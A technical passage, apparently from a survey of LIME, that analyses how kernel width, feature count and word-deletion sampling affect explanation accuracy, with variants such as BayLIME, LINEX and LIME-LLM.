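BayLIME was closest to the truth in both cases, although the gains over LIME are small. This is evidence that outside information can make an explanation more accurate, which is a better reason to use BayLIME than its robustness. Robustness by itself is a convenience, and a user who gets the same answer at every width may conclude that the width doesn't matter for this model when the prior is masking its effect. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is evidence like any other and that discarding it without a sound reason would be unwise.

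### LINEX: agreement between resampled neighbourhoods

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping only what is consistent across several versions of a neighbourhood. Its method, LINEX, randomly draws two new sets, with replacement, from one set of perturbed samples. It fits a coefficient of limited size to each set and adds the two. LINEX adjusts the two coefficients in turn, each until the sum fits that coefficient's set.

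If the estimates from the two sets have opposite signs, the two parts move to opposite ends of the cap and cancel. If they have the same sign, the sum settles at the estimate closer to zero. Separate estimates of +0.30 and +0.12 give +0.12, and estimates of +0.30 and −0.05 give 0. With an odd number of sets, the result is the median. The proof assumes that the features vary independently and that the limit on the total size of the coefficients isn't too strict. Dhurandhar and colleagues prefer no advice to contradictory advice because they have in mind people who want to change a decision. It makes little sense to tell one applicant to raise a value and a nearly identical applicant to lower it.

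On the Iris data, a small table of flower measurements, the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring flowers fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044 with LINEX. Averaging LIME over the two resampled sets reduced it to 0.143. But each explanation used only 10 perturbed samples, compared with LIME's default of 5,000, so there was a lot of noise to remove. On a medical survey with 500 samples, LIME's coefficients already had consistent signs, scoring 0.981 out of 1, and LINEX scored 0.979.

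Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried LINEX on a company's fraud detector. The company's experts found that the explanations, and especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. For an index where a low value means a risky country, LINEX mostly gave the negative coefficient that the experts expected, while LIME often gave a positive one. They report no such count for LIME on the same invoices. An explanation that matches the experts' expectations may also still be wrong about the model.

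LINEX does not solve the kernel width problem. Both resampled sets come from the same samples with the same kernel, so they differ only by chance. If "came" has a clearly positive coefficient at ν = 0.25, both sets will produce a positive one, and LINEX never compares this with the negative coefficient at 0.1. The main results are averages over five widths, from 0.05√d to 0.75√d, which shows that the gains don't depend on one lucky setting, but LINEX cannot choose among the widths.

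One could adapt the idea by giving each set a different width. "Came" would then get a coefficient of 0. That is prudent if the user needs advice that holds in both neighbourhoods, but the user couldn't tell from the coefficient whether the model ignores the word.

### Choosing a width for a purpose

OptiLIME, BayLIME and LINEX all leave open how large the neighbourhood should be, because that depends on what the user wants to know. One case in Bladen and colleagues' data has a value of −0.35 in the second column, just below the threshold. If a user can change only the first column, the explanation should show that it makes no difference. If a user can change both, the explanation should show that the first column starts to matter after a tiny change in the second. Neither explanation is wrong, but a narrow kernel suits the first user and a wider one suits the second.

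For text, a user who wants to know how the model reacts when about a tenth of the words are missing can set ν to about 0.07, or 7 in the units of the code. By the arithmetic above, the effective sample size is then 23% of n. The user therefore needs about 14,000 samples to match the effective sample size that 5,000 samples give at the default width, and more than that to match their precision.

Zhao and colleagues say the best available strategy is to try different widths and check whether the explanations make sense, but that this inevitably introduces error and bias. Choosing the width before looking at the explanation avoids some of that bias, and the user can then check the result at a few other widths. If a coefficient keeps its sign from ν = 0.1 to 0.5, the choice of width hardly matters for that word. If it changes sign, as with "came", the user can delete the word from the complete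 text and record the change in the score, then do the same on copies that already lack a third of their words. Comparing the two results shows directly, without a kernel, whether the word's effect depends on its context.

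## What changes as the number of features grows?

The complaint that LIME works poorly with many features can refer to d, the number of interpretable features, or to K, the number of features LIME shows. If a loan model has 100 columns and the explanation lists ten of them, d = 100 and K = 10. A large d affects the samples and their weights, while a small K affects which features appear and their coefficients.

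### How many samples do more words require?

Mardaoui and Garreau proved how many samples are enough for LIME's text coefficients to settle. Suppose f always lies between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − η, the whole list of d coefficients is within a distance ε of its value for unlimited samples, provided that n is at least a constant times

d⁹ e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies this bound by 512, or slightly more once the logarithm is included. For a review of 30 distinct words at the default width, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the full bound is about 10⁹⁶ samples. An infinitely wide kernel would remove the exponential factor, but the bound would still be about 10²⁶. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee at the default of 5,000 samples.

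But far fewer samples may be enough. Runs with 5,000 samples agreed with the theory on reviews of 29 and 35 distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau also saw no visible loss of accuracy on a document with a larger vocabulary (52 distinct words according to their text, 537 according to the figure's caption).

They suspect that their proof overstates the role of d, and their formulas support this. The proof uses the inverse of a matrix that records how often words occur together in the samples. This inverse determines how much sampling errors are magnified in the coefficients. The proof allows for magnification by 70d^1.5 times an exponential factor, and 70d^1.5 alone is about 11,500 for 30 words. For a very wide kernel, the exact formulas give a magnification of about 6, whatever d is.

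If the surrogate's errors are about equally large in all samples, with a mean square of s², the same formulas give a variance of roughly 6s²/n for one coefficient under a very wide kernel. With s = 0.1 and n = 5,000 samples, the coefficient's standard deviation is about 0.0035, whether the text has 30 words or 300.

The noise stays the same, but the effects being measured usually shrink. If 30 words together raise a score by 0.5, they contribute 0.017 each on average, about five times the noise. If 300 words together raise it by 0.5, the average is 0.0017, half the noise. The few words with the largest effects will still stand out, but the order of the rest will be close to random. If the typical contribution falls in proportion to 1/d, the number of samples must grow as d² to keep the same relative precision, which is a large increase but far smaller than d⁹.

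Longer texts are easier for LIME in one respect, because words the model doesn't use can get coefficients closer to zero. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, LIME provably gives a coefficient of zero to table columns that the model doesn't use, but they could not prove this for text. For the "both needed" model and a very wide kernel, their formula gives each unused word a coefficient of −1/(d(d − 1)), where d is the number of distinct words in the text. That is −0.05 for five distinct words and about −0.001 for 30.

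### Why wide tables have no near samples

For text, LIME draws the number of deleted words evenly from 1 to d, so documents of any length produce both lightly and heavily altered copies. It doesn't guarantee this mix for tables, because it draws each numerical column's quartile separately, and the result differs from the original's quartile about three times in four. As columns are added, the share of columns that differ in each sample gets closer to 75%.

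At the default width of 0.75√d, a sample that differs in m columns has a weight of exp(−m/(1.125d)). When m is 75% of d, the weight is 0.51. The table shows how tightly the weights cluster around 0.51, giving their range for samples within one standard deviation of the average m.

| Columns d | Typical weights | Effective sample size | Samples in 5,000 that match at least half the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
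| 10 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 98% of n | about 390 |
| 30 | 0.48 to 0.55 | over 99% of n | about 14 |
| 100 | 0.49 to 0.53 | over 99% of n | almost certainly none |

With 100 columns, the kernel gives every sample nearly the same weight. LIME therefore fits its regression to the whole region it samples, and few of those samples resemble the original row.

The fraud model from the section on kernel width flags an order if exactly one of two columns, price and weight, matches the explained order. With only these two columns, the default width gives the price a coefficient of +0.32. If the table gains 98 columns that the model doesn't use, the coefficient rises to +0.50. The default width grows with √d, so a sample that differs in weight now counts almost as much in the fit as one that matches. Close to the explained order the coefficient should be negative, so the extra columns have moved the explanation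 further from the local answer.

A narrower kernel cannot make up for the lack of nearby samples. For the average weighted sample to match the original in half its columns, the kernel width ν must be about 0.67. The effective sample size is then n × 0.75^d, so 5,000 samples are equivalent to about 280 with ten columns and less than one with 30. With 30 columns, LIME would need about 1.6 million samples to match the effective size that 5,000 samples give with ten.

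Visani and colleagues describe the same problem and connect it to the general result that, as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest points from a given point end up almost equally far away. They trained a gradient-boosted model on 100 variables of credit data. LIME's explanation consisted of many small coefficients, nearly all the same size, and they concluded that LIME couldn't separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones. They attribute this to LIME computing the weights over all d columns before selecting K of them.

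The clustering of weights is probably only part of the reason for that flat list. If the columns contribute separately to f, the weights don't affect the coefficients, so the clustering can only matter through interactions. A model with 100 variables may also rely a little on each one, especially if many carry overlapping information. One explanation of one model can't separate these causes. Computing the distance over only the K selected columns would spread the weights out again, but a sample could then count as near even if it differed in every column LIME had dropped.

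Visani and colleagues advise reducing the number of variables before training the model. This helps a bank that is still building its model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one, because retraining it on fewer variables would produce a different model.

### What a shorter list does to the coefficients

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* makes the usual argument that K, the number of variables in the regression, should be chosen carefully because adding variables may raise local fidelity but make the regression harder to interpret.

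A 2019 paper proposes a rival method based on counterfactuals. In LIME, the choice of K, the number of features kept, determines the length of the explanation and can also change the coefficients of the features that stay, because LIME refits the surrogate after dropping the others.

For tables, this hardly happens. LIME draws the columns independently, even if they are strongly correlated in the training data, and the default kernel keeps them independent. Apart from noise and the small ridge penalty, a column's coefficient therefore does not depend on which other columns are in the regression. Correlation in the training data can still affect the explanation through the model. A model trained on ten near-copies of the same variable may rely on each a little. Each copy then gets about a tenth of the coefficient, and all ten may be left off the list, although together they could be the main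 reason for the prediction.

LIME's sampling makes the on/off variables for text correlated, because a sample that is missing one word is probably missing many others. The coefficients of the K words kept in the surrogate therefore include some of the effect of the words left out of it. For a long text at the default width, if f is a sum of separate word contributions, each coefficient is off by roughly the sum of the left-out words' contributions divided by K + 4.

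Suppose the top word in a long review contributes 0.10 to the score, the words ranked 6th to 10th contribute 0.25 in total, and all the words below 10th contribute 0.20 in total. With the same model and samples, the top word's coefficient is 0.10 when the regression includes every word, about 0.114 when K = 10, and 0.15 when K = 5.

The selection rule can also change which words appear. When K is 6 or less, the default is forward selection, which begins by fitting each word on its own. At first, a word's apparent coefficient therefore includes about a fifth of the contributions of all the others. Suppose a long review scores 0.9 and the empty text 0.4, so the contributions add up to 0.5. A word that contributes +0.10 then appears to contribute 0.10 + 0.40/5 = +0.18, and one that contributes −0.20 appears to contribute −0.20 + 0.70/5 = −0.06. Forward selection ranks the first word higher,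 although the second has twice the effect. The distortion shrinks as more words are added, but a short explanation of a confident prediction may still leave out the strongest evidence against it.

When K is above 6, LIME fits all the words first and ranks them by the absolute size of their coefficients, which puts the −0.20 word ahead. Raising K from 6 to 7 therefore changes how LIME selects words as well as how many it selects, so the longer list may omit words that were on the shorter one.

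Forward selection and ranking by coefficient can select different columns in tables too. Forward selection ranks columns by how much they improve the fit, and a column whose sampled values almost always match the original can't improve it much. Suppose 95% of samples share the applicant's employment category, which has a coefficient of 0.20, and 25% share the income range, which has a coefficient of 0.15. If all samples are weighted equally, income explains more than twice as much of the variance, so forward selection picks it first, while ranking by coefficient puts employment category first.

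### What experiments have measured

Few experiments vary d or K while holding everything else fixed. Knab and colleagues found no standard practice for evaluating LIME variants, and about half the papers they surveyed had no available code, which makes such comparisons harder.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) comes close to a test of K. It removes the top features in LIME's ranking and scores how the model's predictions respond, averaged over a test set:

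| Black-box model | Top 3 removed | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 41 | Top 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| Random forest | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

For XGBoost, removing three features has almost the same effect as removing 82, so a longer list would add little by this measure. Under the framework, the neural network's steep drop is a sign that the top three features are the important ones. But most of the drop comes between the 10th and the 41st feature, and LIME's default list of ten would not show those features. The test also does not refit the surrogate with a different K, so it can't show how the coefficients change.

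The most direct experiment on the number of features, d, uses images, because a researcher can divide the same image into more or fewer patches. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) did this on four image datasets in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*. They measured how closely the surrogate matches the black-box model at the original image, across its neighbourhood, and at the closest altered image that the black-box model classifies differently.

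In such a test, both the finer patches and the sampling can change the fit. In their version of LIME, the number of removed patches depends on the kernel setting and not on d, the total number of patches. If samples lose four patches on average, they lose a quarter of an image with 16 patches but only a sixteenth of an image with 64. The surrogate then has to match the model over a smaller range of changes, which is easier. A closer match with more patches would therefore not be enough to show that finer patches give a better explanation.

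Comparisons across datasets are harder to interpret. In experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, LIME's error for a neural network at a kernel width of 0.1 rose from 0.018 on a table with 9 columns to 0.064 with 13 and 0.219 with 32. For a random forest on the same three tables, the error fell from 0.072 to 0.041 and 0.038.

*Regional Explanations* warns that the kernel width is especially hard to choose in high dimension. On a credit table with 20 features, halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients. This shows that the problem can arise with a moderate number of features, but not that it gets worse as the number grows. The comparison had no reruns at the same width, so some of the reversals may be sampling noise in coefficients close to zero.

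### Fewer, larger features

One way to address these problems is to group the features. LIME already does this for images, where grouping is hard to avoid. Sevillano-García and colleagues point out that an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and that a single pixel means nothing to a person. Knab and colleagues describe similar groupings for other data, such as stretches of a time series, or the vocals, piano and drums in a recording. For text, the natural groups are phrases and sentences.

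Grouping reduces d and makes the effects larger relative to the noise. If a review's 300 words form 20 sentences that together raise the score by 0.5, the average sentence contributes 0.025, compared with 0.0017 for the average word. Grouping also removes interactions within a group. In the earlier example, a sentiment model scored a sentence 0.8 with "not bad" and 0.5 without either word. If LIME treats "not bad" as one feature, its coefficient is +0.30, exactly the amount the score drops when the phrase is deleted. Interactions between groups remain, for example when a reviewer makes a claim in one sentence and retracts it in another.

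The main drawback of grouping features is that opposite effects inside a group cancel. Suppose "Superb acting but dull script" is one sentence of a longer review, and "superb" contributes +0.35 while "dull" contributes −0.25. The sentence gets +0.10 and looks unimportant. If the two contributions were equal and opposite, it would get zero, even though both words strongly affect the model's prediction.

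For tables, the sampling would have to change as well, so that LIME keeps or replaces a whole group of columns at once. If LIME keeps drawing each column separately, only about one sample in a million will match the original in all ten columns of a group of ten numerical columns, so the group's on/off variable will almost always be 0. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

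A user can recover some of the lost detail by working from coarse to fine. Knab and colleagues describe DSEG-LIME, a variant for images that arranges the segments in a hierarchy and lets the user choose how fine the explanation should be. For text, a user could explain the sentences first, then explain the words of one sentence while keeping the others intact. In a review of 20 equally long sentences, the second step never removes more than a twentieth of the text, so its samples stay much closer to the original than those of ordinary LIME. Each sentence examined this way requires another set of queries. A user who examines only the sentences with large coefficients will miss those where strong effects cancel, so it helps to include a few with coefficients near zero.

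## Why is sparse text hard to sample?

A collection of documents has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, but a single document uses only a few dozen or a few hundred of them. Text is called "sparse" because a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary is almost all zeros for any given document. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) uses newsgroup posts that contain 19,666 different words, so a post with 30 distinct words uses 0.15% of the vocabulary.

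### Words that the document lacks

For text, LIME makes its samples only by deleting words from the original document, so any vocabulary word that the document lacks has the value 0 in every sample. Mardaoui and Garreau can therefore ignore those words, which simplifies their proofs.

LIME samples a text only by removing words from it, which matters when a prediction depends on words the text doesn't contain. Suppose a classifier marks a customer's email as routine unless it contains "refund", "lawyer" or "complaint". The email "Thanks, the parcel arrived today" contains none of these, and neither does any shortened copy of it. The classifier therefore gives every sample the same score, and LIME returns a coefficient of zero for each word. That is correct for the five words in the email, but it gives the user no reason for a confident prediction. The classifier marked the email as routine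 because the three words are missing, and LIME can't show this with any kernel width or number of samples.

In the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, where the explanation lists "no fatigue" as evidence against the diagnosis. If fatigue is a column in a table, LIME can switch it from "no" to "yes" and record how the prediction changes. But LIME samples text by deleting words, so it can't run this test on a doctor's free-text notes that don't mention fatigue.

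A user who suspects that the absence of a particular word matters can add the word to the text and query the model directly. Testing every absent word in the newsgroup vocabulary this way would take almost 20,000 queries, even if each word were tried in only one position.

### How rarely LIME deletes one word alone

The most direct way to learn what a word does in a document is to delete that word and leave everything else in place. LIME rarely does this. It draws the number of deleted words evenly from 1 to d, so one sample in d lacks exactly one word. Each of the d words is equally likely to be that word. Among n samples, about n/d² therefore lack one given word and nothing else. With the default of 5,000 samples, the expected numbers are:

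| Distinct words d | Samples that lack any one word | Samples that lack only one given word | Samples that lack only one given pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 30 | 167 | 5.6 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

In a document of 200 distinct words, LIME tests at most about 25 of them by deleting only that word.

Removing many words at once does no harm when words act independently. If "superb" adds 0.35 to the score regardless of the words around it, a copy that lacks "superb" and 14 other words is just as informative as one that lacks only "superb", because the regression accounts for the other 14. Each word is missing from about half of the copies, so LIME has about 2,500 copies without it and 2,500 with it.

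Rare single deletions become a problem when a word's effect depends on how much of the text is left. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, the influence of a sample on a word's coefficient in a long text is proportional to

π · t(1 − t)

where π is the sample's kernel weight and t is the share of words missing from it. The factor t(1 − t) is the variance of an on/off variable that is 0 with probability t. It is small for nearly complete texts because almost every word is present in them, so they say little about what happens when a word is gone. At the default kernel width, samples that lack less than a tenth of their words supply only about 6% of the influence on a coefficient. Samples that lack more than half supply 24%.

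If "recommend" raises a long review's score by 0.30 when at least nine tenths of the words are present, but has no effect in shorter fragments, LIME gives it a coefficient of about 0.017. A word that adds 0.30 in the fragments but nothing in the nearly complete review gets about 0.28. A reader of the bar chart would conclude that the second word strongly affects the prediction, although deleting it from the review changes nothing. More samples would make both coefficients more precise without correcting this problem. A narrower kernel would help, but it would make the coefficients less precise, as already described.

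Leave-one-out checks the full text by deleting each word in turn. This takes d queries, or 200 for the longer document, compared with LIME's 5,000. But it has a weakness with redundant words, as the 2016 experiments below show.

### Deleting one word changes the others

Many text classifiers don't read words directly but a TF-IDF vector, in which a word scores high if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the entry for word j is

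φⱼ = mⱼvⱼ / √(Σ m²v²)

where mⱼ is the number of times the word appears in the document. The factor vⱼ is log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ the number that contain the word. The square root in the denominator runs over all words in the document and scales the vector to length 1.

Because of this scaling, deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. In a review of 30 equally weighted words, each has the value 1/√30, or 0.18. If LIME deletes 15 of them, the value of each remaining word rises to 0.26, and if it deletes 24, to 1/√6, or 0.41. If a linear model gives "superb" a weight of 0.5, the word adds 0.09 to the score of the complete review and 0.20 to the score of the six-word fragment. So a model that is linear in TF-IDF values isn't linear in LIME's on/off variables.

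Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what this does to the coefficients. For a linear model and a very wide kernel, they found that the coefficient of word j is

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · φⱼ

where λⱼ is the model's weight for the word and φⱼ is its TF-IDF value in the complete document. LIME therefore overstates the contribution of "superb" by about a third and gives 0.12 instead of 0.09. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking and the signs are right. Words that the model ignores get coefficients close to zero.

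The 1.36 comes from averaging the inflation, 1/√(1 − t), over two groups of samples:

1.36 ≈ 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15

Here 1.22 approximates the average inflation over samples that keep word j, and 1.15 approximates it over samples that keep both j and another given word. The first group lacks a third of its words on average and the second a quarter, and 1.22 and 1.15 are the inflation at exactly those shares. Averaging the inflation itself gives higher values, 1.33 and 1.20, because large values of t push the average up. The factor for a very wide kernel is then 1.6. The same calculation with the default kernel, which discounts heavily shortened texts, gives about 1.31. That is close to 1.36, which probably explains why 100 default runs on a review with 29 distinct words matched the 1.36 formula well. Mardaoui and Garreau found this match surprising because they had assumed an infinitely wide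 kernel.

The approximation also assumes that no single word makes up much of the vector. If a post repeats a rare name so often that it accounts for half the sum under the square root, deleting the name raises every other word's value by 41%. If the linear classifier gives the name a weight of zero and the other words contribute 0.40 to the score, deleting the name raises their contribution to 0.57, so LIME gives the name a negative coefficient. The score does rise when the name is deleted, but a user could wrongly infer that the classifier has learned something about the name.

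### Fragments the model never saw in training

Deleting words also turns sentences into fragments, so "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad". Grammar doesn't affect a classifier that only counts words, but one that uses word order was trained on complete sentences, and its predictions for fragments may be erratic. LIME then fits the surrogate to these erratic predictions along with the sensible ones.

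In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy three classifiers lose on such inputs. Each was a version of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and was fine-tuned for one task: predicting the sentiment of film reviews, whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, or whether an answer to a question about a paragraph is correct.

| Input | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
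|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete texts | 87.8% | 90.9% | 69.1% |
| Loss with one word deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Loss with one word replaced by BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Loss on LIME's samples | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting one word barely lowers the model's accuracy, but LIME's samples, which lack half their words on average, lower it a lot. Part of this drop comes from missing information rather than erratic behaviour. If LIME deletes "superb" from a short review, the remaining words may not reveal the sentiment, and any reader would get it wrong about half the time. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from confusion over broken grammar. It also counts all samples equally, whereas LIME gives little weight to those missing the most words.

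Rahnama and Boström compared LIME's samples with real documents. They repeated the newsgroup example from the 2016 paper with 1,079 training posts and explained the classifier's predictions for all 717 test posts. For each test post, they used maximum mean discrepancy to test whether the perturbed samples could have come from the same distribution as the post's nearest neighbours in the training set. This test measures how far apart two sets of points are and rejects a common distribution if the distance is too large to be chance. They then ran the same test on the classifier's predictions for the two sets. The table shows how many of the 717 test posts had a common distribution rejected at the 5% level in each comparison.

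| Sample size | Texts differ | Predictions differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 | 239 |
| 5 | 681 | 209 |
| 10 | 710 | 336 |
| 20 | 717 | 515 |
| 50 | 717 | 697 |
| 100 | 717 | 716 |
| 200 | 717 | 717 |

With 20 or more samples, the texts LIME generates differ detectably from neighbouring posts in every case, and with 200 or more, the predictions do too. Rahnama and Boström conclude that random deletion isn't a reliable way to generate data for LIME. They also judge that the surrogate matches the classifier not much better than random, and find that in some cases the match is worse where the distributions differ more.

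Hardly any local method could pass this test. LIME's samples are all variants of one post, while the neighbours are separate posts by different people, so the two sets would differ even if every sample were a fluent and natural edit. A larger sample also lets the test detect smaller differences, which is one reason the counts rise so steadily. LIME needs the outputs for its samples to reveal how the classifier handles the original post, and a difference in distribution doesn't show whether they do. The link with a worse fit is more relevant, but it held only in some cases.

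### Filling the gaps with a language model

If the problem is that removing words leaves fragments, a language model can fill the gaps. Pham and colleagues tested this by replacing each word LIME removed with BERT's most likely word for that position. They used 1,000 samples per text and otherwise kept LIME's default settings.

The first test of the explanations was how well they agreed with the phrases that people had marked as positive or negative in film reviews. Filling the gaps with BERT slightly reduced this agreement, from an F1 score of 0.568 to 0.557. Training BERT further on film reviews beforehand didn't help. The second test was to remove each method's top 10%, 20% or 30% of words from the dataset, train new classifiers on what was left, and measure the drop in accuracy. A larger drop means the method had found more informative words. By this measure, filling the gaps was slightly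 but consistently better.

These results are mixed, and neither measure directly tests the classifier being explained. People mark the words they find important, and the retraining test uses new classifiers. Tests that query the original classifier have a different bias, in that they favor methods that alter the text in the same way as the test. Pham and colleagues showed this with two simpler methods. Leave-one-out deletes a single word, while input marginalization replaces it with BERT's suggestions and averages the resulting scores. Leave-one-out did better when the test deleted the top-ranked words (0.424 against 0.473, where lower is better), and input marginalization did better when the test replaced them using BERT (0.492 against 0.507).

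A language model that fills gaps may also put the original word back, a problem that deletion avoids. When "hot" is missing from the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997. Input marginalization therefore gives "hot" a score near zero whatever the classifier does with it, and the score stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights. BERT guessed a single missing word correctly 49% of the time on film reviews, 60% on sentence pairs and 65% on reading comprehension.

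The same thing can happen in LIME. If the language model restores a deleted word with probability p, the text still contains the word in that share of the samples that LIME codes as lacking it. For a word with an independent effect b, the coefficient shrinks to about

(1 − p) · b

When a language model fills in removed words, it sometimes restores the original. If two words each add 0.20 to the prediction, and the language model restores the first 10% of the time and the second 90%, they would get scores of 0.18 and 0.02. The second word looks irrelevant because it is easy to guess. This problem should be smaller in LIME than when words are replaced one at a time, because half the context is usually missing, which makes the word harder to guess.

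*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate the samples. For each sample, the method chooses which words must stay unchanged, and the language model fills the gaps so that the text reads naturally. In half the samples it chooses words that should preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half words that should change it. For the second half, the prompt forbids replacing important deleted words with synonyms, such as "terrible" with "poor". Mihaila and colleagues contrast this with LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the score to one word.

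LIME-LLM uses only 20 samples per text, all from a single request to the language model. Mihaila and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. They kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a word marked by human annotators above an unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

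| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (partition version) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, ahead even of Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. But LIME's score of 0.255 on the ungrammatical sentences is strange. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar, and a method with no signal would score 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on the ungrammatical sentences and 0.664 on the hateful posts, better than LIME-LLM on both. This would happen if LIME's coefficients had the wrong sign, for example because they belonged to the opposite class.

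The kernel width raises another doubt. Mihaila and colleagues report a default of 0.75, but the default in the text code is 25. If they ran the text code with 0.75, a 20-word sentence missing one word would have a weight of about 0.003, and the regression would have little to fit except the original sentence. Either doubt makes the reported gains over LIME of 34% to 135% poor evidence that fluent samples are that much better.

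Agreement with human annotators also doesn't reliably show how the classifier works. LIME-LLM preferentially removes words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and asks a language model to reverse the label. Its explanation may therefore reflect the words that the language model associates with sentiment, which are probably similar to the ones annotators would choose. A correct explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on the header word "Posting" would have scored badly on this measure. The score also depends on the language model used, and fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude.

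With 20 samples and a sentence of 20 distinct words, the surrogate has 21 coefficients, counting the intercept, but only 20 data points. Many sets of coefficients then fit equally well, and the regression penalty determines which one LIME returns.

### Where plain deletion finds the right words

The best evidence for deletion comes from models whose important words are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each set. They limited the models to at most ten words for any one review and checked how many of those words appeared in a ten-word LIME explanation. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them for both types of model and both kinds of review.

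"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested a greedy method that repeatedly removes the word contributing most to the predicted class. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because changing one word often had no effect on a tree's prediction. When "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive label, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out would assign neither word any importance. Many of LIME's samples lack both words. Deleting many words at once therefore helps with redundant words, even though it describes the model's behavior on the complete text less directly.

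The test was favourable to LIME in some respects. It used 15,000 samples, three times the current default, and settings tuned by cross-validation. The two types of model whose important words were known used only the presence or absence of each word, so broken grammar couldn't affect their predictions. The test also measured how many of the important words LIME listed, but not whether their coefficients were right.

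Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs do cover the coefficients. If a model outputs 1 when one given word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME with unlimited samples gives that word exactly 1 and every other word 0. Their larger example is a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In on/off variables this is

f = z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃

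with z₁ for "food". Adding up the earlier values for a long text and a very wide kernel gives "food" 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the other two words 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. In 100 default runs on a review with 35 distinct words, the three words stood out clearly, and "food", which decides the outcome alone, came first.

The same tree also shows that LIME's explanations miss the effect of absent words. In a review that contains "about" and "everything" but not "food", LIME gives those two words a weight of 0.5 each, but the explanation doesn't show that "food" would have been enough.

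Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended this kind of analysis to a small neural network with attention, the mechanism behind BERT and today's large language models. Their network turns each word into a vector, called its value, and averages the values using attention weights that it computes from the words. A final linear layer turns the average into a score. In their analysis LIME replaces a removed word with a placeholder token. With a very wide kernel, they found that the coefficient of a word is approximately proportional to

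W(αv − α₀v₀)

where α is the word's attention weight, v is its value and W is the final layer. The symbols α₀ and v₀ stand for the same quantities when the placeholder is in the word's position. (With several attention heads, which do this in parallel, the formula averages over them.)

Attention weights, which people often read as an explanation, are never negative, so they can't indicate whether a word raises or lowers the score. A word may also receive much attention while the final layer cancels its effect. The formula shows that LIME's coefficient includes the final layer, so it reflects both the direction of a word's influence and any such cancellation. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example, "popular" had the highest average attention, while LIME marked "questionable" as a strong negative influence.

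The formula also shows that a word gets a coefficient near zero if it contributes about as much as the placeholder would, even when both contribute a lot. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the placeholder carefully.

The proof assumes that every word in the document is different and that the document is long, but much shorter than the maximum length the network accepts. In this network, filler tokens fill the unused positions and count toward the average. Replacing some of the document's words therefore hardly changes the total by which the network divides the attention weights, so the words act almost independently. With TF-IDF, the corresponding total changes a great deal. The result is less reassuring when the document fills most of the model's input, and it covers only one layer. On real reviews with repeated words, the Euclidean distance between LIME's coefficients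 and the formula averaged 0.81. For a review with 71 distinct words, that is about 0.1 per word, and whether that is small depends on the size of the coefficients.

### Explaining a large language model

In LIME-LLM, a language model writes the samples used to explain an ordinary classifier. Mihaila and colleagues haven't tested the method on models that generate text, where they expect perturbation and locality may work differently. They cite MExGen, a 2024 method, as an extension of perturbation-based explanation to such models.

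The first difficulty is that LIME needs a number from every query. If a large language model reports the probability of "yes" for a yes/no question, LIME can use that probability. If the model returns only text, the user has to construct a score, such as the share of "yes" among ten repeated answers, which increases 5,000 queries to 50,000.

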